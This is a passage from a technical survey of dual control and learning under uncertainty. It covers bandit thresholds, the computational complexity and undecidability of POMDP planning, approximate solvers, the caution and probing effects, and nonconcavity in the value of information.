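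A suitable guess for the value function is

[W^(1−R)/(1 − R)] · exp(½Am² + B)

where A and B depend only on time. The wealth term scales out of the Bellman equation, and the remaining terms are either constant or proportional to m². The equation for A then has an explicit solution, and the optimal share of wealth in the stock with τ years left is

m / [Rσ² + (R − 1)Pτ]

An adaptive investor, who ignores future learning, would choose m/(Rσ²). This equals the optimal holding when R = 1, the case of logarithmic utility, so that problem is separable. Anticipating learning makes the investor hold less stock if R is above 1 and more if R is below 1. When R is below 1, the formula for the optimal holding applies only while its denominator is positive.

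For instance, suppose the estimated excess return is 5% a year with a standard deviation of 5%, the stock's annual volatility is 20%, relative risk aversion R is 4 and the horizon is 20 years. The adaptive investor puts 31% of wealth into the stock, but the optimal share is 16%. Ordinary volatility adds 20 × 0.04 = 0.8 to the variance of the 20-year log return. An error in the estimated mean affects every year in the same direction, so uncertainty about the mean adds 20² × 0.0025 = 1.0. Michael Brennan pointed out in 1998 that this effect matters for long-term investors.

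### Two-state bandits in continuous time

Continuous time also simplifies some bandits. If information arrives continuously, the belief moves only slightly at each instant. The expected change in the value function then depends on its curvature at the current belief but not on its slope, because beliefs have no predictable drift.

Suppose a risky arm pays at an average rate of either H or L, with normally distributed noise of variance σ² per unit of time, and a safe arm pays S, which lies between them. Let b be the probability that the rate is H, and ρ the discount rate. While the decision maker uses the risky arm, the value function, measured as a payoff rate, satisfies

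V(b) = L + (H − L)b + [b²(1 − b)²(H − L)²/(2ρσ²)] V″(b)

This is a linear ordinary differential equation. The solutions that remain finite as b approaches 1 are

V(b) = L + (H − L)b + C(1 − b)((1 − b)/b)^ν

where ν is the positive solution of ν(ν + 1) = 2ρσ²/(H − L)². The last term is the value of being able to switch to the safe arm later. At the belief b* where the decision maker switches, V must equal S and its slope must be zero. These two conditions determine C and

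b* = ν(S − L) / [H − S + ν(H − L)]

With the payoffs from the earlier two-option example (H = 0.8, L = 0.3 and S = 0.5), a discount rate of 0.1 and σ = 1, the threshold for b is 0.19. An adaptive planner would require b to be at least 0.4.

Solving the same equation for S gives the Gittins index of a risky arm:

[(1 + ν)Hb + νL(1 − b)] / (ν + b)

At b = 0.35 the expected payoff is 0.475, but the index is 0.605. With several independent arms like this, the decision maker can compute every index by hand.

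In 1999 Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris used the model with normal noise to study several players who learn from each other's trials. In 2005 Godfrey Keller, Sven Rady and Martin Cripps studied a version in which only a good arm produces successes, which arrive at random times at rate λ. The same formula, with L = 0 and ν = ρ/λ, gives the threshold for one player.

These solutions depend on the belief being a single number and the choice being between only two options. If the risky arm had three possible payoff rates, the belief would need two numbers and the ordinary differential equation would become a partial differential equation, which usually has no closed-form solution.

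### Reduction without a formula

The investor's learning becomes active if their trades are large enough to move the price by an unknown amount. *Optimal adaptive control with separable drift uncertainty* treats a class of problems that includes this one. The observed state Y changes according to

dY = λ·f(t, Y, u)dt + σ(t, Y, u)dW

where λ is unknown, u is the action and W is random noise. The function f is known, so the unknown enters only as a multiplier.

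For any bounded prior on λ, the posterior density is proportional to the prior times

exp(λX − ½λ²Z)

where X and Z are two running totals that the controller can calculate from past actions and observations. X adds up the changes in Y, each weighted by f/σ², and Z adds up f²/σ² over time. The belief therefore needs only two numbers, even if the prior is not conjugate. This turns the problem into a partial differential equation in time, Y, X and Z.

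The equation has a unique solution in a suitable sense, and one can construct a control whose cost is as close to the minimum as desired. But there may be no control that achieves the minimum. Václav Beneš, Ioannis Karatzas and Raymond Rishel found this in a special case in 1991. They could construct an optimal control only after allowing the controller to use extra randomness.

These problems usually have no closed-form solution. In a stylised robotics example with quadratic costs, the problem would reduce to Riccati equations if the strength of the control's effect were known. When that strength is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the problem's special structure makes the computation manageable but doesn't give a closed form, so the solution is approximated with neural networks. The improvement over the certainty-equivalent controller is small at the start, but larger at some later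 combinations of state and belief.

### Small finite systems

A dual control problem can also have an exact solution if the system is small enough. Jan Sternby gave one of the few examples in *A Simple Dual Control Problem with an Analytical Solution* (1976), for a system with only a few possible states.

In an even simpler case, the goal is to keep a position x at zero, with a penalty of x² after each move. The position changes by θu, where u can be −1, 0 or 1, and θ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. There is no noise, so a single non-zero action reveals θ, leaving an ordinary control problem.

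If x starts at 1, doing nothing costs 1 per period. A trial moves x to either 0 or 2. If x moves to 0, there are no further costs. If it moves to 2, the costs are 4, then 1, then nothing. With two periods left, a trial costs 2.5 on average and doing nothing costs 2, so the controller should do nothing. With three periods left, doing nothing costs 3 and a trial still costs 2.5, so the controller should run the trial. An adaptive planner would never run it, however many periods were left.

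## Why is computing the solution so hard?

A dynamic program can still have a numerical solution when no formula for the solution exists. In principle, a computer can store the value function as a table, with one entry for each combination of physical state and belief, and fill in the table backwards from the last period. But the table is often far too large. For broad classes of problems, computer scientists have shown that there is almost certainly no fast general method. For some problems with an infinite horizon, they have proved that no general method exists at all.

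### The size of the belief state

A normal belief about k unknown coefficients consists of k means and k(k + 1)/2 variances and covariances. The unknown-gain problem has one unknown coefficient, so its belief consists of only two numbers, m and P. Each extra number multiplies the size of the table.

| Unknown coefficients | Numbers in the belief | Table entries with ten values per number |
|---|---|---|
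| 1 | 2 | 100 |
| 2 | 5 | 100,000 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 billion |
| 6 | 27 | 10²⁷ |

Tse's simulated system had six unknown parameters. A normal belief about them takes 27 numbers: 6 means and 21 variances and covariances. Even a crude grid with ten values for each number has 10^27 entries, and a computer that filled in a billion entries per second would need about 32 billion years to complete it for a single period. If the controller also has to estimate the system's three state variables, a normal belief about all nine quantities takes 54 numbers, and the same kind of grid has 10^54 entries. Bellman called this growth the curse of dimensionality.

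The table can stay small if the unknown has only a few possible values. *A New Heuristic Approach for Dual Control* (Santamaría and Ram, 1997) considers an agent that has to bring a car to rest at a target without knowing whether the car's mass is 1 or 5. The agent sees the car's position and velocity, so those two numbers and the probability that the car is light describe its situation. Control and learning still interact, because the agent discovers the mass only by applying force, and the best policy for the light car overshoots the target with the heavy one. But with 100 values for each of the three numbers, the table would have a million entries.

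### Partially observed Markov decision processes

Computer scientists usually study learning problems with finitely many possibilities as partially observed Markov decision processes, or POMDPs. A POMDP has a finite set of states, and the controller may be unable to see the current one. In each period the controller chooses an action, the state changes according to known probabilities, and the controller receives an observation whose probability depends on the state. The belief is a list of probabilities, one for each state. In this model, an unknown parameter is a part of the state that never changes.

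*Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) traces the model to a 1965 paper by Åström and the first study of algorithms for it to Richard Smallwood and Edward Sondik in 1973. Smallwood and Sondik showed that with a finite horizon the value function is piecewise linear and convex in the belief. A plan specifies a first action and an instruction for each observation that might come next. Its expected payoff under a belief is the average of its expected payoffs in each hidden state, weighted by the belief, so it is linear in the belief. The value function is the highest of these linear functions at each belief, which makes it piecewise linear and convex.

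The earlier choice between a safe and a risky option has six possible plans over two periods. Here b is the probability that the risky option's success rate is 0.8 rather than 0.3.

| Plan | Payoff if the rate is 0.3 | Payoff if the rate is 0.8 | When it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe twice | 1.00 | 1.00 | b below 0.325 |
| Risky, then risky after a success and safe after a failure | 0.74 | 1.54 | b from 0.325 to 0.7 |
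| Risky twice | 0.60 | 1.60 | b above 0.7 |
| Safe, then risky | 0.80 | 1.30 | Never |
| Risky, then safe | 0.80 | 1.30 | Never |
| Risky, then safe after a success and risky after a failure | 0.66 | 1.36 | Never |

A solver can discard the last three plans, a step called pruning. Three pairs of numbers then describe the value at every belief, so the solver needs no grid.

Computing the solution is hard because the number of possible plans grows so fast with the number of periods. Suppose there are two actions, and each can lead to two observations. A plan for n periods then specifies a first action and, for each observation that could follow, a plan for the remaining n − 1 periods. There are 2 plans for one period, 8 for two, 128 for three and 32,768 for four. For five periods there are about 2 billion, and for six about 9 × 10¹⁸.

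Solvers prune after every step, so they never list all of these. But Fijalkow and colleagues note that the value function can still have exponentially many pieces, and pruning cannot remove a plan that is best for some belief. According to *A Survey of Algorithmic Methods for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*, exact methods for finite horizons are impractical even for problems of modest size.

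### Planning for selected beliefs

Most practical solvers do not try to find the best plan for every belief. Point-based value iteration, which Joelle Pineau, Geoffrey Gordon and Sebastian Thrun introduced in 2003, works with a finite set of beliefs. At each step it keeps only the best plan for each belief in the set, so it never keeps more plans than there are beliefs in the set. The controller could carry out any of these plans, so the calculated value is never higher than the true one.

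A point-based solver can miss the optimal plan if its set leaves out beliefs that the plan can lead to. In the two-option example, suppose the set contains only the starting belief, b = 0.35. For the last period, the solver keeps the safe option, which pays 0.5, and discards the risky one, which pays 0.475 on average. One period earlier, it can't evaluate repeating the risky option after a success, so it wrongly recommends playing safe twice. If the set also includes 0.589, the belief after a success, the solver keeps both options and finds the optimal plan. Point-based solvers therefore build up the set by simulating actions and adding the resulting beliefs.

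As Fijalkow and colleagues explain, the error of point-based value iteration depends on how densely the chosen beliefs cover the possible ones. A related method, heuristic search value iteration, calculates lower and upper bounds on the value and can make the gap between them as small as desired. Both guarantees hold for discounted payoffs.

Other solvers represent the current belief by a collection of possible hidden states, simulate many futures from it, and choose the action with the best average result. They plan again after each observation, so they don't need a policy for beliefs that never arise.

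These methods can handle problems of vastly different sizes. Pineau and colleagues tested their method on a problem with 870 states. In 2010 David Silver and Joel Veness applied a sampling method to a version of the game Pac-Man with about 10⁵⁶ states. The method played well, but nobody could compute the optimal policy for comparison. Exact solutions are much more limited. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) presents an exact algorithm for problems with several candidate models. It was much faster than the only earlier one, but its worst-case running time still grows exponentially.

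Engineers use similar ideas when the unknowns are continuous. *Approximate Dynamic Programming Strategy for Dual Adaptive Control* treats a system that accumulates its inputs and has an unknown gain. The method simulates the system under several control policies and records which combinations of state and belief occur. It then solves the Bellman equation only at those points and estimates the cost elsewhere from nearby points, adding a penalty to keep the estimates reliable.

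If the belief has no fixed form, the solver has to approximate it too. *A Pontryagin Maximum Principle on the Belief Space for Continuous-Time Optimal Control* (Bayer, Ben Naamia and colleagues, 2026) represents the belief by a set of simulated states and fits a function to the simulated costs. To keep the fitting manageable, the controller uses only recent observations. The method looks for a policy that small changes cannot improve, which may not be the best policy overall.

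### Finite horizons and PSPACE

None of this rules out a cleverer exact method. Complexity theory addresses that possibility by measuring how the work grows with the size of the problem's description. A problem is in the class P if a computer can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of that size. It is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. It is in PSPACE if the memory required grows no faster than some fixed power of the size, however long the calculation takes. PSPACE contains P and NP. Its hardest problems are called PSPACE-complete, and a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

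*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) compares problems with visible and hidden states. When the controller sees the state, finding an optimal policy is in P, for finite horizons and for infinite ones with discounted or average costs. When the state is only partly observed and the horizon is finite, deciding whether some policy achieves a given expected payoff is PSPACE-complete. The horizon counts towards the size of the problem, so a problem with 1,000 periods is larger than an otherwise identical one with 10. Brice and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, the complexity is unknown when the horizon is written compactly as an ordinary number.

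Showing that the problem is in PSPACE is the easier half of the proof. A computer can work through the tree of possible actions and observations one branch at a time, storing only the current branch. With two actions, two observations and 20 periods, the tree has about a trillion branches, but each is only 20 steps long.

The other half requires a reduction, a quick recipe that turns every instance of a known hard problem into a POMDP with the same answer. The known problem involves a logical formula made of clauses, such as

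(x or y) and (not x or not y)

The variables receive their values in a fixed order. The controller chooses some of them, and visible coin tosses decide the rest. The question is whether the controller can make every clause true however the coins land. This problem is PSPACE-complete, and one way to turn it into a control problem is as follows:

1. Before the first period, chance selects one clause at random and hides the choice.
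2. The variables receive their values in order. The controller sees each coin toss, and also sees whether the hidden clause is true yet.
3. At the end, the controller pays 1 if the hidden clause is false and nothing if it is true.

If the controller can always make every clause true, its lowest expected cost is zero. If it cannot, under any policy some sequence of tosses leaves a clause false, and that clause may be the hidden one, so the expected cost is positive. Seeing that the hidden clause has become true doesn't help, because by then the controller has nothing left to do. A fast method for computing the lowest expected cost would therefore also solve the logical problem.

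In the example, suppose a coin toss sets y before the controller chooses x. The controller can then choose the opposite of y, which makes both clauses true and the cost zero. If it has to choose x first, one of the two clauses depends on the toss. That clause is the hidden one with probability ½ and false with probability ½, so the lowest expected cost is ¼. With 50 coin tosses, a policy may need a separate answer for each of about 10¹⁵ sequences.

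The hardness comes from this branching, not simply from having little information. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of observation in finite-horizon problems.

| What the controller observes | Complexity | What a plan looks like |
|---|---|---|
| The state, in every period | In P | One action for each state and period |
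| Nothing | NP-complete | A single list of actions |
| The state with a fixed probability, otherwise nothing | NP-complete | A new list after each sighting |
| The state occasionally, with other signals in between | PSPACE-complete | A tree that branches on the signals |
| Any kind of signal | PSPACE-complete | A tree that branches on the signals |

Noisy signals can make the problem harder to solve than no signals at all, although they never lower the best achievable payoff. When several controllers act on separate observations, as in Witsenhausen's problem, the general finite-horizon problem is harder still, and provably has no polynomial-time solution.

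### Approximate answers and simple policies

An approximate answer would be enough for most purposes. The reduction above does not show that finding one is hard, because with m clauses and n coin tosses the lowest cost for a false formula can be as small as 1/(m2ⁿ), and only a very precise calculation could distinguish that from zero.

Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, close much of this gap. They studied polynomial-time methods that guarantee a policy within a constant factor, or a constant amount, of the optimum. For several variants of the problem, they found that such methods either do not exist or exist only if certain complexity classes are equal, which most researchers believe they are not. Guaranteeing a constant amount is demanding because, if a method always came within 1 of the best total payoff,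 one could make the error tiny by multiplying all the payoffs by a large number, running the method and dividing the answer by the same number.

Searching only for policies with a short description makes the problem somewhat easier. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* (2000) places this task in the class NP^PP, which lies between NP and PSPACE. Even evaluating one such policy is hard, because it requires summing the results of a huge number of possible observation sequences.

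These results mean that, unless the classes are equal, a point-based solver can't be guaranteed to finish quickly on every problem. It can still find a good policy for a particular problem, and its upper and lower bounds may show that the policy is good.

### Infinite horizons and undecidability

With an infinite horizon, a planning question can be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly for every input, however much time and memory are available. In *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved this for the question of whether an infinite-horizon POMDP has a policy that achieves more than a given payoff. The result covers discounted payoffs, undiscounted totals and long-run averages.

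The proof starts from probabilistic automata. A probabilistic automaton has finitely many internal states and reads a string of letters, each of which moves it to a new state at random. Computer scientists already knew that it is undecidable whether any string gives the machine a better than, say, 50% chance of finishing in one of certain states. One can test all strings of up to a million letters and still not know whether a longer one would succeed. Choosing a string is like controlling a POMDP without any observations, with the letters as actions.

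The 1999 paper extended the result to approximate solutions. The journal version, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003), limits this extension to undiscounted objectives. This limit matters because most economic models of learning discount future payoffs, which makes approximation possible.

Suppose no payoff is larger than r in absolute value, and the discount factor is δ. If the planner ignores everything after the first N periods, the total changes by at most

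δᴺr/(1 − δ)

*Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) uses this bound to show that the value can be approximated to any precision. With r = 1, 66 periods are enough for an error below 0.01 when δ = 0.9, and 917 are enough when δ = 0.99. A computer can in principle solve the resulting finite-horizon problem, but with two actions and two observations, 66 periods have about 5 × 10³⁹ possible histories.

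The discounted value can be approximated to any precision, but the threshold question is still undecidable because the value may exactly equal the threshold. A precise enough calculation will show which is larger if they differ, but no amount of precision can confirm that they are equal, and no algorithm can recognise every case in which they are. Such ties don't matter to a decision maker who can tolerate a small error.

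In undiscounted problems, the distant future never becomes negligible. *Ergodic Unobservable MDPs* (2024) attributes the difficulty of long-run averages mainly to the lack of a contraction property. With discounting, each application of the Bellman equation shrinks the largest error in an approximate value function by at least the factor δ. Without discounting, that error may not shrink. Fijalkow and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which the goal is to maximize the probability of ever reaching a target. No algorithm can reliably distinguish problems in which the highest achievable probability is above ⅔ from those in which it is below ⅓.

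Occasional perfect observations make it possible to approximate the solution, but the problem remains hard. Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie (2026), in *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs*, study systems in which the controller has some chance of seeing the exact state in every period, as with a sensor that sometimes fails to report. They show how to approximate the best long-run average payoff in exponential time. They also prove that the problem is EXPTIME-complete, so some instances require exponential time even if P equals PSPACE. The problem is this hard even for crude approximations, with any fixed allowed error below ½ when payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

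### When only a fixed parameter is hidden

Most learning problems in this literature are simpler than a general POMDP because the decision maker sees the physical state and the only unknown is a parameter that never changes. When that parameter has finitely many possible values, computer scientists call the problem a multi-environment Markov decision process. Fijalkow and colleagues point out that conservation biologists call the same structure a hidden-model process, and that medical researchers use a closely related one, the multi-model process, when they are unsure of a treatment model's parameters.

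Finite-horizon problems remain hard under this restriction. In the reduction from logical formulas, the hidden clause is already a fixed parameter, and the controller sees everything else. Deciding whether a Bayesian learner can achieve a given expected payoff is therefore PSPACE-complete even when a fixed parameter is the only unknown. Bovy and colleagues report the same complexity for a decision maker who has no prior and wants to maximize the payoff in the worst environment.

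For goals such as eventually reaching a target, Bordais and Raskin (2026) prove in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* that the best worst-case guarantee across all environments equals the best Bayesian value under the least favourable prior. Unlike the Bayesian version, the worst-case version may require randomised choices. Brice and colleagues prove that with n environments, randomising among n deterministic policies is enough.

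Forbidding the decision maker to learn does not make the calculation easy either. Suppose a doctor wants a protocol that depends only on the patient's current condition and the date, so it cannot respond to what earlier results revealed about the model. For the worst-case version, Bovy and colleagues prove that finding the best such protocol is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. That problem lies between NP and PSPACE.

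The problem is easier when the unknown parameter is the only source of randomness. Each candidate value of the parameter then leads to a single predictable path under a given plan, so the plan needs at most one branch per candidate and has a short description that a computer can check quickly. Bovy and colleagues show that such problems are NP-complete, even when the state is also hidden.

A more useful restriction is to keep the number of candidates small. The reduction uses one candidate per clause, so the number of candidates grows with the formula. Suppose there are only two candidates, 20 periods and a payoff between 0 and 1 in each period. The belief is then a single probability. If the planner rounds it to the nearest of 2,001 evenly spaced values, each rounding moves it by at most 0.00025, which changes the expected total payoff of any plan by at most 20 × 0.00025 = 0.005. Over 20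 periods, these errors add up to at most 0.1, in a total that could be as high as 20. The work then grows only in proportion to the number of physical states, actions and possible next states. With ten candidates, however, the same spacing gives more than 10²⁴ beliefs.

A fixed parameter makes a bigger difference when the horizon is infinite and there is no discounting. Fijalkow and colleagues study POMDPs in which the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state. Multi-environment processes with a prior belong to this class, because the environment never changes and the rest of the state is visible. Fijalkow and colleagues give an algorithm that approximates the highest probability of reaching a target to any desired accuracy for every problem in the class, which no algorithm can do for POMDPs in general.

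When the environment is unknown but fixed, uncertainty about it never increases on average, as a card game from Bordais and Raskin illustrates. A deck has two copies of one card and one copy of another, and the player has to guess which is duplicated. The player initially believes with probability 3/4 that it is card 2. Drawing card 2 raises this probability to 6/7, and drawing card 1 lowers it to 3/5. The player returns each card and may draw as often as they like before guessing. More draws can bring the chance of winning as close to 1 as desired, but no number of draws makes a win certain. If somebody might secretly swap the deck between draws, old draws would gradually become less informative, and the player could become less certain again.

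Bordais and Raskin's algorithm drops an environment whenever its probability becomes very small, then continues with the smaller problem. This does little harm because shifting 1% of the probability between environments changes the best chance of success by at most one percentage point. The memory the algorithm needs grows polynomially if the probabilities in the input are written in a long form, and exponentially otherwise. It is much easier to decide whether the player can succeed with a probability of 1 or arbitrarily close to 1, which takes polynomial time for any fixed number of environments.

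### What worst-case results leave open

A PSPACE-completeness proof describes how the work grows across an unlimited family of problems, some of them built from logical puzzles. It doesn't establish the running time for a single model with a fixed number of states and parameters. Large problems can also be easy because of their structure, as when a bandit has independent arms.

A computer can solve the unknown-gain problem accurately because the problem is small. A table with 1,000 values each for m and P has a million entries. If the planner compares 200 actions at each entry and uses 20 representative outputs to calculate each average, one period takes 4 billion evaluations, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes or less. Economists have solved several models of experimentation on similar grids. With a second unknown coefficient, describing the belief would take five numbers instead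 of two. A table with 1,000 values for each number would have 10¹⁵ entries, so the planner would have to use a much coarser grid or work only with sampled beliefs.

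## What shape does the optimal policy take?

Some properties of the optimal policy can be proved even when the policy itself cannot be written down. In the unknown-gain problem with a positive estimate m and a positive target r, the expected future cost depends on the action u only through u², the precision it adds. The actions u and −u are therefore equally informative, but if u is positive, its current cost is lower by 4mru. The best action therefore has the same sign as m, however many periods are left.

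The optimal action is at least as large as the cautious action rm/(m² + P), which minimises the current cost. Dividing the output by u gives y/u = θ + e/u, a reading of θ that is less noisy when u is larger. The decision maker could always add noise to this reading to reproduce the one from a smaller action, so a larger action never raises the expected future cost. Choosing less than the cautious action would therefore raise the current cost without lowering the expected future cost.

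There is an upper limit too. With two periods left, learning can save at most r²P/(m² + P) next period, because the cost of the noise remains whatever the decision maker knows. Moving away from the cautious action by d raises the current cost by (m² + P)d². The best action must therefore satisfy

rm/(m² + P) ≤ u ≤ r(m + √P)/(m² + P)

With n periods left, the same argument puts √((n − 1)P) in place of √P, so a longer horizon leaves more room for experiments.

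### Caution and probing

These limits reflect two opposing effects. Caution makes the action smaller than the certainty-equivalent action r/m, because a larger action multiplies the error in the estimated gain. Probing makes the action larger than the cautious one, because a larger action gives more information about the gain. The table shows the result for P = 1, r = 3 and two periods.

| Estimated gain m | Certainty-equivalent action | Cautious action | Optimal first action |
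|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 | 0.30 | 1.35 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.20 | 1.25 |

Probing matters most when m is close to zero, because the cautious action then reveals almost nothing. At m = 2 the cautious action is already informative, and the optimal action is only slightly larger. In all three rows the optimal action is below the certainty-equivalent one, so caution lowers the action by more than probing raises it. The upper limit above implies that this is always true with two periods left if m is at most √P.

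Bar-Shalom and Tse split an approximate cost-to-go into a deterministic part, a caution term and a probing term. The caution term covers uncertainty that the current action cannot reduce, though the action does change how much that uncertainty affects the cost. The probing term covers the uncertainty that will remain when the controller makes later decisions. In one of their examples, the caution term rises steadily as the first action increases, while the probing term falls.

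Their examples concern a position that follows x′ = ax + bu + c + noise, where the controller does not know b and wants to keep x near zero for two periods. Four of their seven simulated cases show how the balance changes:

| Case | Certainty-equivalent first action | Best first action |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated gain −0.5, acting is costly | 2.53 | 1.63 |
| Estimated gain −0.5, acting is cheap | 5.30 | 2.46 |
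| Estimated gain 0, acting is cheap | 0 | 1.67 |
| Estimated gain −0.5, acting is cheap, weaker drift, no penalty on the first position reached | 0.34 | 0.85 |

Bar-Shalom and Tse conclude that caution dominates in every case except the one with an estimated gain of zero. The last row is also an exception if we judge by the size of the action. In that row, the first-period penalty depends only on the effort of acting, not on where the position ends up, so a trial adds little penalty. Probing does not explain the whole increase, because a controller that ignored all later observations would already choose 0.49.

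Bar-Shalom (1985), in *Stochastic Adaptive Control and Estimation Enhancement*, summarises later work that classifies control problems by which effect dominates, to identify those where a sophisticated algorithm is likely to do much better than a simple one.

### Two equally good actions

Caution and probing can also give the objective more than one local minimum. Suppose m = 0, P = 1 and r = 3, with two periods left. The current cost is 10 + u², and the expected cost next period is 1 + 9A(u), where A is the average calculated earlier for m = 0.

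| Size of first action | Current cost | Expected next cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 20.00 |
| 0.5 | 10.25 | 8.58 | 18.83 |
| 1.0 | 11.00 | 6.90 | 17.90 |
| 1.2 | 11.44 | 6.38 | 17.82 |
| 1.5 | 12.25 | 5.74 | 17.99 |
| 2.0 | 14.00 | 4.94 | 18.94 |

The best first actions, which minimise the total, are about 1.20 and −1.20. Doing nothing (u = 0) is a local maximum of the total, so a small trial in either direction is better. The derivative is zero there, so a planner who looked only for a zero derivative could wrongly choose to do nothing.

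This tie arises at m = 0 whenever r is greater than 1. Averaging the two best actions gives zero, which is worse than either. This can cause problems for numerical methods that store the policy at a few beliefs and average between them.

A small change in the estimate breaks the tie but leaves both valleys in place. At m = 0.1 the derivative is zero at three actions:

| Action | Total expected cost | Type |
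|---|---|---|
| 1.35 | 17.05 | Global minimum |
| −0.04 | 19.92 | Local maximum |
| −1.04 | 18.48 | Local minimum |

A search that starts at −1 and always moves downhill stops at −1.04, where the cost is 8% above the minimum. At m = −0.1 the signs are reversed. As m rises through zero, the best action jumps from −1.20 to 1.20, although the belief has barely changed. The lowest achievable cost changes continuously, with the sharp peak described earlier.

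### When a little information is worth nothing

The best expected payoff is always a convex function of the belief, so free information cannot hurt. However, Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that, under certain conditions, a very small amount of information has no marginal value. If a larger amount is valuable, the marginal value must increase over some range, so the value of information is not a concave function of its amount.

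Suppose a signal y has probability q(y | θ, t), where θ is the parameter and t measures how informative the signal is. At t = 0 the signal carries no information. The decision maker sees the signal, chooses an action a and receives a payoff π(a, θ). Radner and Stiglitz assumed that there are finitely many parameters and signals, that q is differentiable in t at zero, and that the best action after every signal approaches the same action a₀ as t approaches zero.

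Raising t slightly from zero changes both the actions and the probabilities of the signals. The change in actions has no first-order benefit, because a₀ was already the best action under the prior. The change in probabilities has none either, because every signal still leads to almost the same action. In symbols, the marginal value is

Σ b(θ) π(a₀, θ) Σ ∂q(y | θ, t)/∂t

with the sums over θ and y. The probabilities of the signals always add up to one, so their changes add up to zero, and so does the whole expression.

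The unknown-gain problem illustrates the result. Suppose that m = 0, P = 1 and r = 3, and that a decision maker with one action left can first buy a reading of θu + e. A reading of strength u = 1 is worth 3.10, but one of strength u = 0.1 is worth only 0.09, about a thirty-fifth as much. If the seller charges a fixed price per unit of u, the decision maker buys nothing at prices above 3.12, buys a reading of strength 0.86 just below that price, and would not buy a weak reading at any price.

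Chade and Schlee's *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (2001) extends the theorem to infinitely many parameters and signals and uses examples to show why the theorem's conditions matter.

**The best action must change smoothly.** In the earlier choice between a safe and a risky option, the decision maker is indifferent in the last period when the belief b is 0.4. At that belief, a signal that moves b up or down by ε with equal probability is worth 0.25ε, so even a weak signal has a positive marginal value. At b = 0.35, the same signal is worth nothing unless ε exceeds 0.05, because a smaller shift in b never changes the choice.

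**Information must not arrive too fast.** Suppose the signal reveals θ completely with probability t and otherwise reveals nothing. If the loss is the squared error of a guess, the signal is worth t times the prior variance, so the first increase in t is worth as much as any later increase of the same size. The theorem doesn't apply here because it requires every signal to have only a small effect on beliefs when t is small, and this signal still has a small chance of revealing everything.

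**Whether the value of information starts with a slope of zero depends on how information is measured.** Several economic models, including Richard Kihlstrom's 1974 model of consumers who learn about product quality, measure it by the number of independent observations. Taking t readings of θ, each with noise variance 1, is equivalent to observing √t·θ + e. For small t, the distribution of this signal changes much faster with t than that of tθ + e, and the differentiability condition fails. If the loss is again the squared error of a guess and the prior variance is P, the value is P²t/(1 + Pt), which is concave in t. With the signal tθ + e, the value is P²t²/(1 + Pt²), which starts with a slope of zero.

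Changing the units does not remove the problem, because the decision maker cares about value minus cost. Chade and Schlee prove that if this difference has separate peaks, it still has them after any increasing change of units. In the example above, demand jumps because the seller charges for u. If the seller charged for u² instead, the decision maker would start with weak readings and buy more as the price fell.

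The value of information can also fail to be concave in the number of observations. In another of Chade and Schlee's examples, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the payoff is 2a − θa². The expected payoff after t observations is 1.5 + 0.5eᵗ, so each observation is worth more than the one before. This happens because the payoff has no upper limit when θ is 0, and a decision maker who is nearly sure that θ is 0 can choose a very large action. Giuseppe Moscarini and Lones Smith showed that the value of an extra observation must eventually fall when there are finitely many possible actions and parameter values.

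Later work refines both points. *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* gives a condition for zero marginal value that involves only the signals, not the decision maker's preferences. In *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, Whitmeyer (2024) finds that one natural measure of information makes its value concave everywhere, while another almost never does.

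In experiments, the relevant units cannot be chosen freely because the action determines both the information and its cost. Chade and Schlee note that the theorem's conditions on the signal hold for y = θu + e with normal noise. This explains the second valley in the case m = 0.1. A small negative action raises the current cost at a rate of 0.6 per unit, but its information has no marginal value at first, so the total cost rises. A larger negative action provides enough information to bring the total cost well below that of doing nothing.

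The effect also complicates models in which several firms learn about demand while competing. A firm may have two best responses to its rivals, with every action between them worse, so there may be no equilibrium in which every firm chooses its action without randomizing.

### Multiple optima in control models

Control researchers first found these multiple optima in computations. David Kendrick reported them in 1978 in an economic control model with unknown parameters. An analytical explanation did not appear until 1991. Mizrach's paper *Nonconvexities in a stochastic control problem with learning* studied linear systems with one state variable, quadratic costs and unknown coefficients, and traced the multiple optima to the probing term.

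Amman and Kendrick (1995), in *Nonconvexities in Stochastic Control Models*, found that the caution term can also cause nonconvexity. In these models, the caution term includes the effect of today's action on how much existing uncertainty will add to later costs. That effect need not be convex, even though the current-period penalty for uncertainty in the unknown-gain problem, Pu², is. Both papers use Bar-Shalom and Tse's division of the cost-to-go, so their results identify which terms in that division can cause the nonconvexity. The exact objective can also have several minima, as the two-period calculation shows.

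Amman and Kendrick also described the shape of the probing term, which helps algorithms look for the global minimum. Tucci (1998), in *The Nonconvexities Problem in Adaptive Control Models*, presents a simple method that uses ordinary downhill searches to detect multiple minima and find the lowest.

The optimal policy can still jump when the system has a physical state. In *Dual Control of an Integrator with Unknown Gain*, Karl Johan Åström and Anders Helmersson study the system x′ = x + θu + e and display its optimal policy in a way that makes it easy to compare with the certainty-equivalent and cautious rules. If the estimated gain is zero and the target is x = 0, then by symmetry u and −u are equally good at every position, so the policy must jump wherever the best action is not zero.

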